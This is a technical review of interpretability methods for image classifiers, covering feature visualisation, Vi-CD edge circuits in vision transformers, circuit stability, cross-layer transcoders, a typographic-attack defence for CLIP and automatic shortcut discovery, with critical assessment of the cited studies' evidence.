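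Researchers can also show what a unit responds to with a feature visualisation, an image that a program generates to activate the unit strongly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* that these images can mislead. They built networks in which a unit's visualisation shows any picture they chose, although the unit behaves normally on ordinary photographs. A person could therefore find the visualisation easy to interpret and still be completely wrong about what the unit responds to.

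Visualisations are often hard to read because only maximising a unit's activation tends to produce repetitive patterns. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) address this in *VITAL* by adjusting the image until the network's responses to it resemble its responses to real pictures. For a class, the real pictures are 50 random training images of that class. For a neuron inside the network (here, a whole channel), they use the image patches that activate it most and give more weight to the responses that are relevant to that neuron according to LRP.

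In one test, 42 people tried to predict how covering part of a picture would affect a unit in ResNet-50. The units were four class outputs and nine inner neurons, all chosen at random. MACO and the Fourier method are older techniques that maximise activation, and DeepInversion generates images only for classes.

| Visualisation | Correct, class outputs (%) | Correct, inner neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
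| *VITAL* | 100 | 95.2 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | – |
| MACO | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Fourier | 90.5 | 87.3 |

This task is much better evidence than a rating because it has a correct answer and concerns what the network computes. However, the differences between methods are small. The percentages fit 42 answers per method for the class outputs and 126 for the inner neurons, so *VITAL* leads MACO by three answers on the class outputs and eight on the inner neurons. People did well with every method, including those that Görgün and colleagues criticise as hard to understand. The questions may have been easy, since anyone might guess that covering a dog's face lowers a dog unit's activation.

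The published results include no group that worked without visualisations, which would have settled this, and no group that saw real pictures or heat maps. The lack of a real-picture group is a serious gap, given the older paper *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). If real pictures still work better, there is little reason to generate artificial ones for a circuit diagram.

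In a separate study with 58 people, Görgün and colleagues collected opinions as well as free descriptions. Participants first rated how well a visualisation matched the name of a class, and then how well a visualisation of an inner neuron matched image crops that strongly activate it. *VITAL* received far more high ratings than the other methods. The second rating favours *VITAL* because it generates images to match the network's responses to such crops.

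The third part was fairer because people described a visualisation in their own words without knowing the class. A language program then measured how close each description was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for *VITAL* than for the other methods. So people can recognise the subject of these images, which they must be able to do to use them.

A visualisation can be easy to recognise because it shows things the classifier ignores. Görgün and colleagues found this with the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. When they weighted the network's responses by their relevance to the class, the visualisation showed little more than the cap and the colour of the spores. The unweighted version, their standard method for classes, included the stem and was closer to what people expect of a mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between what people understand and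 what the model uses. Someone who wants to predict the classifier needs the weighted version, even though it is harder to recognise, because the unweighted one suggests that hiding the stem would affect the classification.

The real pictures used as references for a visualisation also affect what it shows. When the researchers added 20 pictures from other classes to the reference set, ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the visualisations to the intended class. CLIP, which was not used to produce them, recognised only 47.3%, down from 66.6%. ResNet-50's classifications therefore hardly reflect a change that makes the images much less recognisable to another model.

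Units that respond to several unrelated things are also hard to interpret. One channel in ResNet-50 responds to both mattresses and race cars, and another to submarines, lotion and a bird called the bulbul. MACO produces a single image for each of these channels. *VITAL* can sort the patches that activate a channel most into groups and generate an image for each group, which gives people a better chance of noticing more than one meaning.

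### Rating whole circuits

Kwon and colleagues asked 33 people to rate their Granular Concept Circuits, which link channels across many layers. The average ratings out of 5 were 3.65 for relevance to the picture, 4.0 for the diversity of the concepts, and 4.45 for prototypicality, meaning how well a circuit represents what several pictures have in common. More than 90% of the participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% agreed that the method captures more meaningful and diverse concepts than *Visual Concept Connectome*, an older method by Kowal and colleagues.

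People approve of the connections partly because of how the method selects them. It links channels only if they share some of the pictures that activate them most, and the diagram uses these pictures to illustrate the channels, so linked channels tend to look alike. Including the strong connections that this rule leaves out would make the circuit more complete but would probably lower its ratings.

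The comparison with *Visual Concept Connectome* is also lopsided. Granular Concept Circuits cover many details of a single picture, whereas the older method summarises what many pictures of a class share. Someone judging which explanation covers more of one photograph will naturally prefer Granular Concept Circuits. That preference is weak evidence of which method describes the classifier better.

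Even the lowest rating, 3.65 for relevance, is hard to interpret. Kwon and colleagues suspect it was low because their circuits also represent the background and other details. But if a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, a developer most needs to see the circuit for water, which viewers might rate as irrelevant to the bird.

All of these answers are judgments of quality. The study reports no group with saliency maps and no task in which people predicted the network's answer, so its results can't establish whether a circuit is more useful than a saliency map. In the same paper, the researchers themselves analyzed why ResNet-50 mistook a schipperke for a soccer ball, but they did not ask participants to find the cause of the error.

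Researchers have directly compared concepts with saliency maps at least three times, using CRP on the border, CRAFT on the three sets of pictures, and TCAV on the dog breeds. No comparable experiment with people seems to have tested whole circuits. The task by Colin and colleagues would be suitable for one. One group would see heat maps, a second would see concepts without links, and a third would see the same concepts joined into a circuit. Any difference between the second and third groups would come from the connections.

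The experiment would need test pictures that show only some of the parts a network responds to. If a network answers "bus" only when a picture has both wheels and windows, people given a list of concepts and people given a circuit will make the same prediction for an ordinary bus. Only pictures with one of the two parts would show whether people given the circuit had learned how the parts combine. The groups would also have to be larger than in most existing studies. With 30 people per group and 21 answers each, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points or more, even if every answer were independent.

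## Circuits of connections in vision transformers

Some methods look for important connections in a vision transformer instead of important neurons. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split it into one contribution per sending component, change a single contribution for a single receiving component, and measure how the class score changes. Żukowska and colleagues do this with Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), an April 2026 method adapted from ACDC, which finds circuits in language models.

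### Counting the connections

The nodes of the Vi-CD graph are the image input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the class scores. An edge runs from one node to a later node that reads its output. To keep the graph small, Żukowska and colleagues give each attention block one shared input instead of a separate input for each of its heads. For ViT-B, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the edge types they list add up to 2,041 edges:

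| Sender | Into attention blocks | Into MLP blocks | Into class scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | 12 | 12 | 1 | 25 |
| 144 attention heads | 792 | 936 | 144 | 1,872 |
| 12 MLP blocks | 66 | 66 | 12 | 144 |
| All | 870 | 1,014 | 157 | 2,041 |

Heads feed more MLP blocks than attention blocks because the MLP block in their own layer comes after them. With a separate input for every head, the graph would have 11,611 edges, so the shared input makes it nearly six times smaller. The paper gives the reduction as roughly the number of heads, which would be 12, but that factor applies only to the edges into attention blocks.

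A tenth of the 2,041 edges is about 204, few enough to draw on one page, but the diagram is hard to understand. For example, one edge might run from the fifth head in layer 3 to the MLP block in layer 7. In ViT-B, that head sends a vector of 768 numbers for each of 197 positions, and the diagram doesn't show what any of them represent. An edge into an attention block also reaches all 12 of its heads, so the diagram can't show which heads used the information.

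Olah and colleagues could interpret the much larger curve circuit because they knew what the connected neurons detected. Żukowska and colleagues don't label their nodes, so a Vi-CD circuit shows which nodes are connected but not yet what each one detects. They suggest, as future work, looking for the neurons that carry the most meaningful information along each edge.

### Patching one edge at a time

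The search for a class circuit works as follows:

1. Take 128 photographs of the class that the network labels correctly, each with a copy in which plausible background replaces the object.
2. Run the network on both versions and record every node's output.
3. Pick an edge and replace what it carries with the value from the altered picture. If the class score changes by less than a threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise undo it.
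4. Do the same for the next edge, with all earlier replacements still in place.
5. Measure how accurately the network classifies the pictures when only the remaining edges carry information from the original picture.

(The paper's appendix states the rule in step 3 the wrong way round, which would keep the edges that matter least.)

If x is the original picture and x̃ the altered one, the input to a receiver v is

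in_v = Σ_u [ i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃) ]

Here r_u is the output of sender u, and i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. For a kept edge, r_u(x) must be the output that u computes from its own partly replaced inputs. If it were the recorded output from step 2, only the edges that lead directly to the class scores could affect the answer.

Since each edge has its own i_uv, a head can send its normal output to one receiver and the replacement to another. Ablating the whole head can't separate its effects on each receiver.

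*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this strict edge test on language models with a looser one that keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one edge in the circuit. The looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In ViT-B, 204 edges could easily involve most of the 157 senders, so the looser test might leave nearly the whole network active.

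### What a tenth of the edges can do

On ViT-B, each class's circuit classified pictures of that class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges. Small circuits also did well on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The best competing method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. EAP-IG estimates the effects of all edges from gradients instead of patching them one by one. A simpler version, EAP, did little better than removing edges at random.

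Vi-CD's lead over EAP-IG is plausible because Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. In most of their models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. They point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge independently, so it can select edges that don't connect to each other. But Vi-CD needs a lot of computation, since patching every edge once on 128 pictures takes about 261,000 runs for a single class. It is also unclear how many classes the result covers, because it covers every ImageNet class according to the main text, but the appendix lists thresholds for 20.

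The result doesn't mean that the other 90% of the connections are idle. They still carry everything that the network computes from the altered picture, which includes the whole background. Suppose three edges contribute to the score for "waterbird":

| What the edge carries | Original picture | Bird painted over | Loss if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's head | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bird's wing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
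| Water | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, Vi-CD keeps the edges for the head and the wing and drops the one for the water. The circuit still gives the full score of 10, but half of that comes from the dropped water edge. A Vi-CD circuit therefore accounts only for the difference the object makes to the score.

Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps background artifacts out of the circuit, which is reasonable for studying how the network recognises a bird. But if the classifier has the serious fault of relying on water, a developer checking for that fault would still get a clean-looking bird circuit, while Grad-CAM might at least highlight the water. The developer could instead keep the bird and replace the background, but would first have to suspect the background.

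The accuracy test also uses pictures of only one class, so it can't show whether a circuit would accept pictures from other classes too. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes. The merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training, so they didn't always favour one of them.

Circuits for related classes overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones. The Pembroke corgi circuit shares many edges with the Cardigan corgi circuit but few with the revolver circuit, which resembles the circuits for other guns. The pattern also holds for the edges that appear in every repeated run, so it isn't just noise. It suggests that the network reuses connections for things that look alike.

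This sharing makes the edges less useful for explaining a choice between two similar classes. When Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits that separate a pair of classes, most of the edges they found were in both classes' circuits. The network may distinguish the classes mainly by what it sends along these edges, which a list of edges can't show.

### Stopping attacks with misleading text

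CLIP recognizes text in images, which makes it easy to fool. If someone writes "orange" across a photograph of a dog, the model may label the photograph an orange. Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to find the edges that make such typographic attacks work on OpenCLIP, then weakened the attacks by changing what those edges carry. The picture with the text was the original input, and the same picture without the text was the altered version.

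For each sender in the circuit, they recorded its output on pictures with and without the text, scaled the outputs to the same length and averaged the differences. The average is a direction v that points towards "text present". When the network processes a new picture, they remove part of that direction from the sender's output h:

h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

The strength α is adjustable, and the network needs no retraining. With text direction v = (1, 0) and α = 1, an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). An output of (−3, 2) stays the same because it already points away from the text direction.

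The table shows the results for three kinds of text, averaged over the attack words. All figures are percentages, before and after the change.

| | Large text | Several small texts | Text along the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that produced the written label | 39.1 → 2.8 | 39.4 → 1.6 | 39.5 → 3.1 |
| Accuracy on attacked pictures | 34.7 → 50.0 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 57.0 → 55.8 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

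The first row is less informative than it looks, because Żukowska and colleagues report results at the defence strength that cuts attack success by 90%. The more important finding is the loss of accuracy. For large text, the defence recovers 15.3 of the 22.3 points lost to the attack and lowers accuracy on clean pictures by only 1.2 points, so it would raise overall accuracy if more than about 7% of pictures contained such an attack. For text along the border, that share would have to exceed about 40%, so most users would be better off without the defence.

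Żukowska and colleagues used good controls. When they made the same kind of change to equally many connections outside the circuit, attacks didn't become less successful until the model's general accuracy had collapsed, and in some settings they became more successful. The circuit evidently contains connections that matter for the attack. Changing only its connections into early layers was often enough to make attacks less successful, which suggests that the model starts passing on the text's influence early.

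The circuit may not be necessary for this repair. A natural comparison would be to subtract the text direction from every head, or only from the final image vector, without searching for edges. Gandelsman and colleagues repaired CLIP's reliance on backgrounds by removing whole heads. The controls in the Vi-CD study compare one set of edges with another, so they don't show whether using edges improves on these simpler methods. The study also extracted circuits for only 13 words that often cause misclassification, while a real attacker can choose any word. A defender would need to know whether a repair based on the circuit for one word, such as "orange", also works against another, such as "espresso".

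Changing random edges had a larger effect in a second experiment. In the RoCOCO benchmark, the model matches photographs with captions, some of which contain inserted words for dangerous objects. It wrongly retrieved these captions 11.68% of the time. Changing the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this rate to about 5%, while changing the same number of random edges lowered it to about 9%. Roughly two fifths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right edges.

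### Why repeated searches disagree

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, using a different sample of 128 pictures each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Circuits of the same class had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8.

Two circuits of 200 edges each from different runs would share between 150 and 178 edges, far more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. But 22 to 50 of the edges in a single circuit might not appear in the next run. Across the runs, 34.5% of the edges appeared at least 90% of the time. Edges from attention heads to later blocks make up most of the graph, and most of them were unstable.

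*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) criticizes circuit studies for rarely reporting uncertainty estimates, even though each circuit depends on the network, the sample of inputs and the search method. Vi-CD's overlap rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 pictures, so some of the disagreement comes from small samples.

Żukowska and colleagues reply that the rest may reflect real redundancy in the network. Either of two interchangeable edges is enough to preserve the score, as with the backup neurons that pruning can select. The search removes whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other. If two edges are nearly interchangeable, a slightly different sample of pictures could also change which one is kept.

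The best evidence for this reply comes from language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. For example, if A B C D appeared and A B C came up again after some other words, the model should predict D. The researchers used words of different frequencies and repeated each search three times. Circuits for the same kind of word had average overlaps of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model.

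Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. If the edges found only in one frequency group's circuits did a special job, adding them to the shared edges should help mainly with that group's words. Instead, adding them helped with the other groups' words 81–97% as much. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Many of the differences were therefore artifacts of the search. The researchers also built small models that did use different mechanisms for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

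None of this involved images, though the unstable edges in Pythia were also mostly connected with attention. A similar experiment would be easy to do with Vi-CD by exchanging the edges that only one of two runs found and checking whether both circuits still work. Until that is done, redundancy is a good explanation for the overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, but it hasn't been established.

### Keeping only the stable parts

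One remedy for circuits that vary with the sample is to keep only the components found across many samples. *Certified Circuits* does this by running a circuit search on each of 1,000 random subsets of the pictures. In its image experiments, each picture has a 60% chance of being left out of any given subset. A component enters the final circuit if more than 95% of the searches select it, with an allowance for sampling error. A component selected in 600 searches, for example, is left out because the evidence is too mixed.

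The paper proves, with 99.9% confidence, that these decisions remain the same if someone adds, removes or exchanges up to r pictures. In the standard image setting, r is 1, which is a modest guarantee, but the method also works well in practice. On ResNet-101, the certified circuits reached their best accuracy with 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary ones.

These experiments use image models, but the components were channels. The paper tests edges only in GPT-2, a language model. Applying the method to Vi-CD would probably be slow, because the method saves computation by reusing calculations between subsets, which is hard when every patching decision depends on the edges already removed.

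Stability is also weak evidence that a component represents the right thing. For the class "digital watch", the ordinary circuit contained channels that responded to hands and wrists, and the certified one left them out. The paper concludes that certification removes spurious cues. But if a watermark appeared in every training picture of a class, channels that responded to it would be stable and could easily be certified. If the classifier uses wrists to recognise some watches, a developer looking for shortcuts would want those channels in the diagram.

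### How many circuits fit one network?

Even a search that always returns the same circuit could be finding only one of many correct ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

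Méloux and colleagues then assigned a logical operation such as AND or OR to each neuron in these circuits, in every way that fitted its values. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. The criteria for a good circuit gave no reason to prefer one over another. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one interpretation either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

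The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more logical functions at once lowered the number, up to about four functions. An image classifier is much larger than these networks but also has many classes, so the toy results don't predict how many circuits it has.

The only image example is a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contain 3,209 circuits that reproduce the result. The first layers were too big to search, but if they contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This shows that the problem can occur with images, though the network is much simpler than ViT-B, since it distinguishes only two digits and has three neurons in each of its last hidden layers.

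Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. On that view, the edges that Vi-CD found for typographic attacks have already proved useful, even if other sets would work as well. It matters more if someone claims that the network recognised this zebra through these particular connections. Reproducing the network's answer can't establish that claim, just as it can't for pruned paths that run through dead neurons.

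### Circuits and the network's mistakes

Vi-CD searches for class circuits only on pictures that the network labels correctly, so it excludes all the errors that a developer would want to understand. In the steering experiments, OpenCLIP mislabeled about 43% of clean ImageNet pictures.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether circuits reproduce a model's errors. They worked only with language models. In their main task, GPT-2 has to name the recipient in a text where one of two people gives something to the other. It got 884 of 100,000 texts wrong. A circuit counts as matching an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model.

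Four kinds of circuit matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors when everything outside the circuit was set to its average value. Errors are rare, so failing to match them barely lowers the overall score. A circuit that matched 99% of the correct answers and none of the errors would still agree with the model on 98% of all texts.

The gap doesn't appear on every task. On a task about computer code, one circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Errors are also often close calls, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank or disappeared on some multiple-choice questions but remained on the task with the two people.

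For that task, they identified 63 attention outputs missing from a well-known circuit that other researchers had traced by hand. Each output came from a particular head at a particular place in the text. Adding them raised the share of errors the circuit matched on new texts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its match with correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of similar size matched a median of 29.3% of errors.

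Some of the missing heads carried information about the object being given. Replacing that information with the values for "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly matched errors, so the choice of object, which should be irrelevant, had helped produce the wrong name in those cases. A circuit meant to explain the model's correct answers had omitted this influence.

The image results in *Certified Circuits* suggest a similar problem, although the paper presents them as a strength. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that are hard for classifiers, and ResNet-101 got only 7% of the tested ones right, while the certified circuits got 94% right. With the network wrong on 93% of the photographs and the circuits on 6%, the circuits can have reproduced at most about one in 15 of the network's errors. The experiment also favoured the circuits by running each photograph through the circuit for its true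 class. High accuracy in this test shows that a circuit is good at recognising its class, but it is poor evidence that the circuit explains what the full network did.

Vi-CD would need a different kind of picture pair to explain errors. When a network labels an image correctly, the object is a sensible first guess at what to paint over. But if it labels a small black dog as a soccer ball, the connections behind that label may respond to the dog's shape, the grass or something else. Painting over the dog works only if the dog caused the error, so the researcher has to find out what to remove before searching for the connections.

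## Concept circuits used to find and remove shortcuts

The circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found connect attention heads and MLP blocks, but nobody has labelled what passes between them, so a developer couldn't learn from these circuits that a classifier recognises freight cars by their graffiti. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026), Chen, Li and Peng build circuits for vision transformers from features that a person can try to name. They use these circuits to look for shortcuts and remove one.

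### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders, which split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into clearer features, also work on vision transformers. The version in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))
x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the network's vector at one position and b_pre is a learned offset. Each row of W_enc measures how strongly one feature is present, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. W_dec turns the remaining features back into a vector x̂, and training aims to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

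The earlier example with two neurons shows how this helps. The first neuron responds to spaniels, the second to terriers, and both respond to cars. Take an autoencoder with k = 1, no offset and three features that point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71):

| Picture | x | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature kept | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | (1, 0) |
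| Terrier | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| Car | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 3 | (1, 1) |

Cars now have their own feature. Setting that feature to zero removes the car, whereas removing the first neuron turned the car into a terrier.

An autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input, again through a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders for language models to find circuits that pass through MLP blocks and don't depend on a particular input.

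In a cross-layer transcoder, which Chen and colleagues use, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers:

z^l = φ(W_enc^l x^l)
ŷ^l = Σ_(l′≤l) W_dec^(l′→l) z^l′

The vector x^l is the input to the MLP block in layer l, and ŷ^l is the predicted output. The function φ keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. Training reduces the prediction error in all layers and penalizes active features.

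Chen and colleagues chose 6,144 features per layer, with about 35 active at a time. Larger numbers gave more accurate predictions but made individual features harder to interpret. To label a feature, a person looks at the pictures that activate it most and a heat map of where it is active in each one.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

The global concept circuit is meant to show how features interact in general, without reference to any one picture. The raw weight of the link from feature s to a later feature t is

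w_(s→t) = (Σ_l W_dec^(s,l)) · W_enc^t

The sum covers everything s adds to the residual stream in the layers before t. The dot product is large if this sum points in the direction that t responds to. If s adds (2, 1) and t responds to (1, 0), the weight is 2.

ViT-B has 12 layers, so about 74,000 features share a residual stream of only 768 numbers. Many of them overlap by accident, which gives large weights to pairs that rarely occur together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active at once:

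| | Raw weight | Both active | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pair B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Pair A ranks first by raw weight, but pair B has ten times its adjusted weight. Using adjusted weights makes sense for describing what the network usually does, but it makes the circuit depend on the pictures used to measure the rates, although Chen and colleagues call the circuit input-invariant. In a collection where pair A was active together 20% of the time, its adjusted weight would be 0.4 and it would rank first.

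The formula also has no term for attention. In a vision transformer, information from a patch can reach the class token only through attention, so the formula leaves out a step between a patch of graffiti and the label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders mainly capture the MLP blocks and reflect attention only indirectly, and that the global graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

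The global circuits were tested on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, the ten upstream features with the highest weights were set to their average values, and accuracy was then measured. DINO is a transformer trained on images without labels, while the supervised ViT was trained with ImageNet's labels.

| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
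| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by adjusted weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The adjusted weights identified the most important features in all three networks, and the 38-point drop for CLIP is too large to be an accident. The smaller differences are less certain because the table has no margins of error. Removing ten random features also raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, half the size of the drop that the raw weights produced, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. The random comparison is also a weak baseline, as in Kwon and colleagues' ablation test, because most features are inactive.

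More importantly, this experiment tests the features but not the links between them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weights capture genuine relations between concepts, but to test a relation such as "fur texture" to "four-legged animal", they would have to remove the first feature and check whether the second weakened.

### A circuit for one picture

The instance concept circuit contains the features and links that mattered for a particular prediction. Chen and colleagues estimate the strength of each link as

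A_(s→t) = a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s

where a_s and a_t are the two features' activations. They add up each link over all positions in the picture, then discard features that contribute little to the class score and links that have little influence on the remaining features.

For a photograph of a school bus, the circuit leads from features such as "blue" and "grid" to wheels and windows, and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". This is much easier to read than a list of attention heads, but summing over positions loses the arrangement of the parts. In InceptionV1, the weights showed that the car detector responds to windows above wheels. This circuit, by contrast, would look the same for a bus with its wheels on the roof if the same features were active.

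Chen and colleagues measure faithfulness with the class score m:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

"Nothing" means all features have their average values. If the score is 20 with everything, 5 with nothing and 17 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (17 − 5)/(20 − 5), or 0.8. The second measure is the same ratio for everything except the circuit, where a lower value is better because it means the circuit was necessary. On CLIP, transcoder circuits did better than sparse autoencoder circuits by an average of 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on the second measure. The comparison is reasonably fair because the autoencoders had the same number of features and the same sparsity.

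### How well a transcoder can replace part of the network

A circuit read from a transcoder's weights describes the transcoder, so its value depends on how well the transcoder imitates the network. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues tested this in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (April 2026) by replacing the outputs of CLIP's MLP blocks with transcoders' predictions, so that any errors carried over into later layers. The table shows the accuracy in percent of ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP that divides images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, on three image collections.

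| MLP blocks replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 61.74 | 43.36 | 80.86 |
| Last five layers, all positions | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| All 12 layers, all positions | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |
| The same, with a separate transcoder per layer | 53.89 | 39.54 | 70.10 |

The second row is less impressive than it looks, because Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks only at the class token. This model divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches, so 49 of the 50 positions kept their original MLP blocks. The class token could still collect correctly computed information from those positions through attention, which they did not replace.

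Replacing everything lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by 11.5 points, so the substitute must have changed the answer on at least 11.5% of pictures. The losses came mainly from patches in earlier layers. This is a problem for finding shortcuts, because backgrounds such as leaves or water enter the network through those patches. With the same type of transcoder, a version of CLIP with smaller patches lost only about 3.4 points.

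These figures don't apply exactly to Chen and colleagues' circuits, because Chatzoudis and colleagues allowed 128 active features per position instead of about 35 and trained on different pictures. But nothing in the design of Chen and colleagues' transcoder suggests it would avoid the problem.

Unlike separate transcoders, the cross-layer version shows how much each earlier layer contributes to a later one, though it didn't imitate the network any better. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that a patch's features mostly explain the output of their own layer, while the class token draws on many layers.

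A transcoder can predict every output correctly and still misrepresent how the network computed it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small logical network whose workings are known. To illustrate the problem, a network might detect wheels in layer 1, use them to detect a vehicle in layer 2, and use the vehicle to detect a bus in layer 3. A cross-layer transcoder can let the wheel feature write the outputs of layers 2 and 3 directly. The predictions stay the same, but the circuit now goes straight from wheels to bus, without the vehicle step. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this because the shorter circuit needs fewer of them. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, and the paper doesn't test image models.

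Chen and colleagues also propose comparing networks by adding up the global weights between layers. They find dense connections among CLIP's deep layers, stronger early and middle connections in DINO, and mostly links between neighbouring layers in the supervised ViT. They relate these patterns to each network's strengths, such as CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar images. But the comparison covers only three networks, so many other explanations would fit as well. Some of the differences could also come from the transcoders, because Chen and colleagues chose their settings using CLIP and reused them for the other two networks.

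### Graffiti, bird feeders and automatic discovery

Chen and colleagues write that, as far as they know, their work is the first that aims to uncover shortcuts without domain knowledge. For a given class, they choose the feature that most influences the class score. They then compare all earlier features by their global weight to that feature and by how often they occur with it in pictures of the class. They take the pictures from ImageNet and two other collections to reduce the bias of any single one.

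| | Rarely occurs with the class | Often occurs with the class |
|---|---|---|
| High weight | Shortcut | Causal |
| Low weight | – | Shared with other classes |

In a ViT trained on ImageNet, this method marked graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Both are real faults that Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues had already found in a search through all 1,000 ImageNet classes (*Spurious Features Everywhere*, 2022). Chen and colleagues present the agreement as support for their method.

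The method rediscovered two shortcuts, which shows that it can work but not how often. Neuhaus and colleagues published 322 shortcuts in 233 classes. Running the new method on all the classes would show how many of these it finds and how many of its other suggestions are false alarms, but Chen and colleagues report neither number.

The rule in the table also fails in predictable ways. If nearly every photograph of a duck includes water, water occurs often with the class and has a high weight, so the rule classifies it as causal. Using three collections doesn't help if ducks are on water in all of them. The rule could also classify a rare but genuine feature, such as a marking found only on male birds, as a shortcut.

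Chen and colleagues introduced the adjusted weights because a high raw weight between features that rarely occur together is often an accident. But by their definition, a shortcut also combines a high weight with rare co-occurrence. Accidental weights and shortcuts can be told apart only if the feature pairs are common enough in the pictures used for the adjustment and rare in those used for the search.

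A person therefore has to interpret each feature, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. That person also has to know what a freight car is to decide that graffiti isn't part of one. Only the ranking is automatic, and it has a precedent in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024), which scored every attribute detected in Waterbirds by how much it biased the classifier. The ten highest-scoring attributes for each class were mostly land and water backgrounds.

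The original discovery by Neuhaus and colleagues relied on people, and on heat maps. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to the image. For each class, they looked for combinations of late-layer neurons that varied most between the training pictures, so that the class score became a sum of separate contributions:

S_k = α_1 + α_2 + … + constant

One contribution for "hummingbird" was high on images with a feeder, and feeders are visible in 15% of the training images. For each of the ten most promising contributions per class, a researcher looked at a generated image, the five training images where the contribution was highest, and Grad-CAM maps of all six. A contribution counted as a shortcut if the images showed something other than the class and the maps highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and a second person checked the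 results.

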